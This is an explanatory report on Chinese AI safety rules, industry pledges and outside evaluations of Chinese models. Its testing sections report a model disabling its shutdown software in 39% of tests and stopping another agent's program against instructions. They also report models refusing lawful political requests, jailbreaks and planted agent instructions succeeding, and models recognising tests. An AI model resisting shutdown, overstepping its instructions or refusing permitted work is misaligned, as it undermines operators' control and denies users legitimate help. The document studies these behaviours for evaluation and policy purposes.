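|---|---|---|---|
| Who must deal with dangerous capabilities | developers of models with systemic risk must test for them | large frontier developers must publish how they assess them | nobody, under binding rules |
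| Who checks | the EU's AI Office; the code generally asks for outside evaluators too | the state can sue; no compulsory outside evaluation | the CAC, for content |
| What the public sees | summaries, where needed, of frameworks and model reports | the framework, and a report with each new model | the names of registered services |

Chinese law is stricter in one respect, because the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market until it is satisfied, whereas neither the EU nor California requires a licence before launch. If Chinese officials added a test for weapons knowledge to the filing process, they could enforce it faster than most Western regulators. They have the inspectors, the question banks and the power to refuse, and TC260 has described the risk since 2024. The test is therefore missing more because officials have chosen other priorities, or lack the expertise to write one, than because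 they lack the legal power.

European and Californian rules have weaknesses too. Developers do most of the testing themselves and can leave whatever they consider secret out of the published summaries. But outsiders can still compare what a company promised with what it reports, while a Chinese company's test results usually go only to the regulator.

At the federal level the United States is closer to China. On 16 October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, published practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without being instructed to. The practices are voluntary, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains, and mainly concern training and evaluating advanced agents. TC260 had published its own non-binding guidance on agents a month earlier.

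## What Chinese companies promise and publish

No binding Chinese rule requires companies to test their models for weapons knowledge or loss of control, so the companies largely decide for themselves whether to run such tests. Most large companies have signed a safety pledge but publish little about their test results.

Companies used the language of "good" before it appeared in AI policy. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, put "tech for good" (科技向善, *keji xiangshan*) into its mission statement in November 2019, more than two years before the CAC told companies to steer their algorithms *xiangshang xiangshan*. Tencent had its own reasons to want a kinder image, since the website of People's Daily had attacked its most popular game, Honor of Kings, in 2017 for harming young players. It has also followed official campaigns closely. In August 2021, within days of Xi's call for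 "common prosperity", Tencent doubled the money it had set aside for social projects to 100 billion yuan. The slogan covers charity, games and medicine, and includes no standard for judging AI models.

By 2026 executives were repeating official wording almost immediately. On the day of Xi's speech in Shanghai, Xu Li, who heads the AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that the speech had "deeply inspired" him. He quoted two of the speech's headings and promised to bring SenseTime's products and training to more countries. A Chinese executive has little to gain by saying anything else to a state newspaper, so this is weak evidence of what SenseTime believes. The written pledge is more useful because outsiders can compare it with a foreign one.

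### The pledge of December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), which the industry ministry guides, issued six *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The text mentions "AI for good" twice and uses half of a Party formula, that high-level *anquan* should support high-quality development. The first seventeen signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now called Z.AI abroad). ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Two well-known developers, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and StepFun, were not on the list.

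Seven months earlier, Zhipu had also accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two texts overlap most on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and on who is responsible for safety inside a company.

| Chinese pledge, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| I. A safety team with a named leader, and risk management from development to use | assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | close |
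| I. "Realistic safety risk baselines" | thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples, that it should be possible to check | Chinese text much weaker |
| I. "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects | no specific clause | only in the Chinese text |
| II. Red-teaming before a release or update; for large models, tests of reasoning and of performance in fields such as medicine and law | red-teaming by insiders and outsiders for "severe and novel threats"; risk assessment before release and, as appropriate, during training | same method, different targets |
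| III. Protection of training data, user data and business secrets | no general clause on data | mostly in the Chinese text |
| IV. Security tests of hardware and software, and a plan for incidents | protection of unreleased models against hackers and insiders | partly matches |
| V. Disclosure of safety measures, and of a model's abilities, limits and potential risks | the same, plus a published safety framework and fuller information for governments | Chinese text weaker |
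| VI. Research on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | research on risks to society | close |
| No clause | no development or release if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | missing from the Chinese text |

A risk baseline could work like a threshold, but each company decides what is "realistic", does not have to publish its baseline, and promises no specific action if a model exceeds it. A company could find that its model helps people make weapons, record the risk, take some measure against it, and release the model without breaking any of the six promises.

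The Seoul text also has gaps. It lets signatories choose their own thresholds, withhold sensitive commercial details, and change their approach if they publish the reasons. It refers to "severe risks" without naming any weapon or loss of control. The Chinese pledge was slightly more specific about risks, since it mentioned agents that people might be unable to control.

Singer infers from the similar and sometimes identical language that the Chinese drafters worked from the Seoul text. Chinese companies knew of it because its organisers had approached them before the summit. He suggests that the drafters left out the red lines because the government wanted AI to lift the economy and did not want to appear to be overregulating again after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also cautions against dismissing a voluntary Chinese pledge. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance drew up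 recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. However, those rules concerned content, an area where regulators already wanted rules.

### Revision and compliance

CnAISDA released a new version of the pledge in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the new version keeps the first five commitments and adds a seventh, on international exchange. The sixth now covers assessing the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and preventing it in "high-risk scenarios", but defines neither term. The drafters also removed the words about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. The pledge thus moved towards misuse and away from loss of control two months before TC260 made preventing loss of control a governing principle of its framework.

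In the 2025 Chinese version of the pledge, the signatories describe self-discipline as essential to winning society's trust (社会信任), while in the English version they seek the trust of "the international community". Neither version includes the thresholds.

Five companies joined the original seventeen: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None is among the leading developers of general-purpose models. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. A reader commented that the new text was only a plan for follow-up work, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, did publish 43 such practices that summer, but Concordia AI found them generic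 and uninformative about individual companies.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, and 01.AI joined just before the deadline, according to MLex (2025). MiniMax was the third Chinese signatory. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the three had published a framework. By its count, eight of the twenty signatories had broken the promise, though most of the non-Chinese signatories had kept it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists frameworks published by American signatories, but it could not establish how far some of these companies had put theirs into practice.

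SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, has made the largest count of published safety tests. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found safety results for 31 of them, but the companies had published results by launch for only nine. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

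The counting method lowers the percentage. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers searched technical reports, release notes and model cards (fact sheets published with a model). They counted numerical results and substantive findings, for instance on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had run tests. They also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that released a model in ten sizes and published results for only the main one would score one out of ten. Many of the 857 models also predate the pledge. SemiAnalysis warned that the absence of a published result does not prove that no test was run. The count includes no American companies.

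Even so, nine results by launch in almost six years is very few. Companies that published no results may not have broken the Chinese pledge, which covers disclosure of measures, abilities, limits and risks, but not test scores. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it evaluates safety, attacks its own models to find flaws and manages risks internally. Zhang and colleagues note that it has also reportedly tested for self-replication and hacking skills without publishing the results. Outsiders cannot tell how hard those tests were, or what DeepSeek would have done if a model had failed.

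### The Shanghai framework

A research institute has gone further than the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institution with state backing, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on catastrophic risks, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers seven risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
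- AI research that AI systems carry out beyond human control
- deception of the people in charge
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

Three of these (persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons) are mainly about what people do with AI, and the other four are forms of loss of control. None of the seven is about "core socialist values", although an official could use a persuasion test to look for political influence.

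The framework has two kinds of limit. A red line marks an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line warns early that a model is approaching it. The idea goes back to Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory and argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would be a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as a complement to the "responsible scaling policies" of American companies such as Anthropic.

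| Position of the model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Below the yellow line | basic testing |
| At or past the yellow line | stricter tests, stronger protection and more oversight before going on |
| Past a red line | possible restrictions on further development or on public release |

In biology, for example, a model crosses the red line if it lowers the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful agents. Testers cannot wait for a real attempt, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work and dangerous biological knowledge. These are imperfect because someone who gets a correct answer still needs materials and skill. The laboratory applied the scheme to 18 Chinese and foreign models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line.

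This is the best evidence that "safety" can mean the same thing in Shanghai and London. The testers used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Elmgren and colleagues. But the framework is only an example for developers to follow, and the laboratory cannot stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model. The word "restrictions" also leaves even a willing developer some choice about what to do at a red line.

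### Have the companies adopted such tests?

Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in the original languages. They found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. Zhang and colleagues cite this comparison along with a Concordia AI survey, which found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

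This picture changed somewhat in 2026. In September and October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, curbs on offensive hacking in Moonshot's Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance, and work by DeepSeek on agents that cheat on their assigned goals. Staging a release makes sense only if the developer thinks general access might be risky, and limiting hacking guards against a specific dangerous capability. Moonshot's limit is also notable because the company was not among the 2024 signatories. Still, these measures apply to particular models, and the public cannot learn from them in advance which test result would make a company withhold its next model.

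Outside testing is also growing. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, ChinAI reported. In 2025 it examined fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One concern was whether amateurs could get complete attack programs from them. Zhang and colleagues would go further by having regulators require catastrophic-risk evaluations and a published framework. They argue this would fit the existing emergency system, whose first two phases are prevention and early warning. Making these steps mandatory would also remove the main weakness of a voluntary scheme, which is that a careful company may fall behind a careless one.

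### Grades, and a falling standard

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI developers twice a year. In the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public material and a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+, according to the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴”* (2026). DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral each got an F.

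The three Chinese companies were all in the lower half, but one or two ranks matter little here. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an agency report, first puts DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh, but then lists DeepSeek as fifth and Z.AI as eighth. DeepSeek's F fits eighth place better, so the list has probably swapped the two. In that case Z.AI came fifth and Alibaba sixth, and both did better than xAI and Mistral. The index therefore shows a gap between three American companies and everyone else more than a gap between China and the United States.

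The assessment measures what companies do and disclose, not how their models behave. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire, which probably lowered their grades in categories such as information sharing. Mistral also objected that the method doesn't suit companies that let users download and modify their models, and all three Chinese developers could make the same objection. A C+ is also a low target. No company received an A in any area, and the graders found all nine companies' efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

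The Future of Life Institute found that four leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also recently weakened or abandoned the red lines at which they would stop development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited a collective action problem, in that one company gains little safety by stopping alone. The policy director of METR, the testing organisation that had helped Anthropic write its first policy in 2023, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually until it was too late to react.

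American companies have been loosening a promise that Chinese companies never made in their own pledge. This has narrowed the gap between them, though not because of anything Chinese companies did. They now differ mostly in disclosure. American developers still publish frameworks and detailed test reports, and California now requires the largest to do so. Critics could see from these documents that the promises had changed, but outsiders would not know if a Chinese company quietly raised its risk baseline.

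### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese officials count the free release of models as part of AI for good, and such releases are Chinese companies' main contribution to it. According to Global Times, Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, reported in March 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year. Most are "open-weight" models, which means that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and run a copy, but the developer usually does not release the training data and code.

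*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against releasing model weights openly. The November 2026 document is a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.AI, which profits from open release, but its case for openness is strong. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' data there. Speakers of a small language can adapt a model that its developer never meant for them. Outside researchers can check a company's claims and do safety research that requires the weights. Users also depend less on one supplier or government. In June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. It could not have blocked access to a model that people had already downloaded.

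Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users and fix a fault for everyone. After an open release, users can train the safeguards out of their copy and pass it on, and a fix helps only those who install it. Even extra training for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Users can also remove the marks that identify AI-generated content, which undermines China's labelling rules.

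The disagreement is largely about how much danger an open release adds. Tse and colleagues note that the largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, so for now the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. These requirements offer some protection against a lone criminal but much less against a hostile state, and that protection will weaken if small models catch up with today's large ones. Tse and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by scientists from many countries, for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. That may be true of most models but not of the most capable ones.

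They propose keeping the Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines but leaving a wider safety margin for open weights. If a test shows that a model gives a trained biologist some real help with a pathogen, a company with a closed model might release it with filters and monitor who asks about pathogens. A developer of open weights can't rely on either safeguard, so it should treat the same result as a reason to hold back. Developers should also consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope.

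The document deals with misuse and accidents but leaves loss of control off its list of added risks, because Tse and colleagues see no "substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, since a company can switch off its own servers if a closed model starts to resist instructions, but it cannot switch off thousands of copies of an open model running elsewhere. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if evidence emerges, but that may be too late for models already released. Z.AI's part in writing this general guidance also does not fulfil its promise in Seoul. To do that, the company would have to state which risk thresholds apply to its own GLM models and what it will do if a model crosses one.

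Financial pressures may determine whether Chinese companies keep releasing open-weight models before safety concerns do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that observers doubt the companies can continue, partly because training costs keep rising and closed models bring in more revenue. China also introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026, though Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases. If companies closed their best models to earn more, they would gain the control over them that frontier safety researchers ask for, but developing countries would lose much of what Chinese officials have promised to share.

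## How Chinese models behave when tested

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most of what outsiders know about their models comes from tests by universities, governments and safety groups. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

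The two kinds of outside test score refusals in opposite ways. A model loses points on a test of political content if it won't answer a question about Taiwan, but gains points on a test of misuse if it won't help with a cyberattack. A single score for how "safe" Chinese models are would therefore mean very little.

### Political questions

In July 2025 the China Media Project tested three new models in English: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. When asked to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, GLM and DeepSeek named none and said that the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM denied that any such process existed. The article reports only these two questions, and only one model's answer to the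 second, so it doesn't show how common such answers are.

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), ran a much larger test. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than the American models by this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

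The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. Refusals depended more on where a model came from than on the language of the question. Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause but caution that their study can't prove it. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese one from 2025.

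The best evidence on newer models is an experiment from September 2026. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions (216 in all), set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and differing only in the names of the cities and the government. The four main Chinese models tested were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

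| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the first row, because the requests were otherwise identical. Kimi, for example, gave a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it refused and pointed to official channels. The American models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause.

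The Chinese models also refused far more often when a request involved organising people than when it only expressed an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). This held even when the activity supported the government. Research has similarly found that censors on Chinese social media often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, and also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four could reliably tell criticism from mobilisation when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, so confusion between the two does not explain the refusals. Developers may have set the limits broadly because a forbidden answer could harm them more than an unnecessary refusal, but the experiment can't confirm this.

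Counting only refusals understates how much the models restrict their answers. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was roughly 20 percentage points in Chinese, about 42 points smaller than in English. But 23% of the Chinese-language answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the Chinese-language gap, but not to the English level.

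A higher refusal rate on political subjects is not always a sign of censorship. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues used requests that many people would want a model to refuse, such as for help rigging an election or planning a coup. The Chinese models seemed somewhat stricter, but the difference could easily have been chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models.

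CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how often a model's answers agree with misleading Communist Party talking points. Its September 2025 evaluation used 190 questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek V3.1 echoed the talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In November 2025, CAISI used a larger set of questions and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking echoed the talking points in about 26% of Chinese answers and 7% of English ones, but very rarely in Spanish or Arabic.

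Models from other countries also handle political questions unevenly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, and that two Russian models refused very often in Russian. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, August 2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. No Chinese regulator approved those models, so a likely explanation is that they learned from Chinese text that state media had helped to shape.

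### In the weights or on the server

A developer can restrict a model's political answers through training, which changes the model's weights, or by adding a filter to the servers that run it. The difference matters most outside China. A ministry in Nairobi that runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model avoids the developer's filter, but any restrictions trained into the weights remain.

*R1dacted*, by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored but three American models had not flagged as harmful. The researchers kept only questions that triggered censorship, so the total does not show how often R1 censors. R1 refused outright to answer 2.7% of these questions. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. The censorship persisted when people ran the model privately, so at least part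 of it is in the weights.

Two later studies also point to the weights as the source of this behavior. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to agreement with the Chinese government. Its researchers then wrote 30 questions to measure how much the pattern affects the answers. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used 200 images to audit seven downloadable Chinese models that can read images. The shift described in its title makes censorship harder to notice, because users can tell from a refusal that something is missing.

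Filters on the server show up as error messages. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's own service in early 2025, some requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar errors when Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was asked about Taiwan, and concludes that a filter stopped the questions before they reached the model. The experiment by Liu and colleagues cannot separate the effects of server filters from those of the model itself, so some of the 86% may come from filters that a downloaded copy would not have.

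### What the models could do for an attacker

On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is good news for safety even though it is bad news for the developer's marketing.

No model crossed a red line in Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 tests, but the results varied by danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that none of the 18 models reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, while some reasoning models reached it for self-replication and deception. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. An updated report from February 2026 has harder cyberattack scenarios and studies how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It covers five of the original seven dangers, omitting weapons and collusion between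 systems, so the uncertainty about biology remained.

The newest detailed results on cyberattacks come from two government bodies, America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its planned release as an open-weight model. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

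| Test, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Average progress through the 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over a target in the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A real network would probably be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting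 off alarms.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary with the evaluator and the capability tested. In 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and its private tests showed weaker performance than DeepSeek's own report, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had estimated a gap of three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted. The gap may be shorter for cyberattacks, where CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

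CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far they trail American ones. This makes sense for open-weight models in particular, since nobody can recall them after release. Even a model that trails the best American ones could help an attacker break into a hospital's old, unpatched network.

### Whether the models refuse

Chinese models have resisted misuse poorly, though some newer ones have improved. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek-R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their work.

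By July 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was doing better. It refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried to get round its safeguards, and none of the publicly known methods for hijacking agents worked on it. However, when testers gave it ten technical tasks in building attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. (That test came before Moonshot's reported curbs on hacking in the autumn.)

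CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers run on their own servers, but it ran GLM-5.2 from the weights alone, so the comparison was not quite like for like. The results fairly measure what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but Z.AI's own service might have refused more requests. The results also understate the danger, because CAISI left the safeguards in the weights intact and a determined user could remove them.

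Chinese evaluators have found the same weakness. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, rated two of the fifteen coding models it tested as high risk, Zhang and colleagues note. Most of the fifteen lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

Loss of control requires a different kind of test, because the danger is what a model does unprompted. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core staff come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 such tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after being warned that shutdown was near. When testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory,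 although its instructions forbade this.

The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was carrying on with its task more than defying its operators. Fangcun's researchers explain it the same way. A clear instruction mostly solves the problem, but operators have to know to give one. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 versions on several tests. It often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

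Concordia AI has tracked these trends more widely since 2025. Its monitoring platform started with 15 developers from several countries, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter of the year, while safety against loss of control stagnated. These findings cover American developers as well as Chinese ones.

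### Who runs the tests

All of these evaluators have an interest in the result, or at least a point of view. Trump's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to assess Chinese models. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the models "adversary AI" and said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His statement promoted American products as well as warning about security. The reports are more balanced. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and praised its resistance to hijacking.

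Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, helped write the lines it tests against, and develops its own models. Concordia AI co-wrote its guidance on open weights with staff of Z.AI, a developer that any monitor of Chinese models has to assess. CAICT's 2026 assessments cover companies that register for them and end with certificates and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects to do badly can therefore choose not to register. Fangcun took no money, computing power or special access from DeepSeek, but a safety company benefits when people worry about safety. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was also careful to say that the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*.

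Few of the tests are fully repeatable. Pan and Xu list all their questions, but some of their 2023 models will be hard to find. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench, which is public. CAISI keeps its questions on hacking and biology private, understandably, since developers could train on them and some may be hazardous. Outsiders have to trust its grading of a test with only 30 questions. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, where DeepSeek can change the model at any time.

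Because so many parties have a stake in the results, the most convincing findings are those on which opponents agree. CAICT answers to the Chinese government and CAISI to the US government, and both found that Chinese models give too much help with cyberattacks.

### Strict on politics, loose on misuse

DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by the end of 2025, yet it complied with 94% of malicious requests.

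One reason is that developers train for the tests they have to pass. The official test bank of 2,000 questions covers subversion and separatism in detail but has no category for building cyberattacks. Forbidden political questions are also easier to recognize because they usually contain a telling name or event, whereas a request to turn a software flaw into an attack can look just like a security engineer's daily work. This would explain why GLM-5.2 refused requests that stated a bad purpose and accepted technical tasks that didn't.

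A model that refuses often can still be easy to get around. Liu and colleagues found that rewording got the Chinese models to help with about three quarters of the political requests they had first refused in English. Such refusals may be enough for a censor, who mainly needs to discourage ordinary users, but they aren't enough for a biosecurity official, who has to worry about the rare person who keeps trying.

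These results fit Colville's interpretation best. If *anquan* means political security first, Chinese models should be strictest about requests to organise people inside China, as they were in these tests. But political control doesn't explain why Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 to refuse hacking requests. No binding rule required it, and a company that saw safety only as censorship would have had little reason to do it.

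The Chinese evaluators' work gives some support to Sheehan and Singer's view. A month after TC260 listed resistance to shutdown as a danger in version 3.0 of its framework, Fangcun tested whether a model would resist being shut down, and a state newspaper reported the results. Concern about loss of control therefore exists inside China, not only in speeches to foreigners. DeepSeek's results on the shutdown test suggest that this concern has had less effect on the models so far.

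The tests provide the least evidence about whether China's safety diplomacy serves its own interests, because they measure only how models behave. They do show that developing countries that accept Chinese open-weight models as part of "AI for good" get capable systems they can run themselves. These systems still have some of Beijing's political limits in their weights, and their safeguards against misuse are weaker than those of the leading American services.

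## What Chinese scientists and the public say about AI risk

Several of China's best-known computer scientists have said publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Official Chinese texts rarely go that far, but version 2.0 of TC260's framework mentions loss of control as a threat to human survival. Some of the scientists sit on government advisory bodies or run state-backed institutes, so their opinions may influence the government, though specialists disagree about how much.

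### The warnings and the people who give them

Andrew Yao is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, and Xi has praised him in a public letter. Singer and colleagues report that at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "we are going to be eliminated" if nobody acted. MIRI quotes him as saying in June 2025 that large models will deceive people once the models are intelligent enough, and as calling for attention to "existential risks". In July 2026 he warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", by which he presumably meant that people stop thinking for themselves.

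Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and belongs to a national committee on AI governance. He raised the risk of extinction at the UN Security Council in July 2023, and added that nobody had given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect people and that finding one might take decades. Global Times published his remarks. On 29 April 2026, he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so.

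Xue Lan, who advises the State Council and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, spoke on the same panel. He said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Chinese officials make the same complaint when they argue for WAICO.

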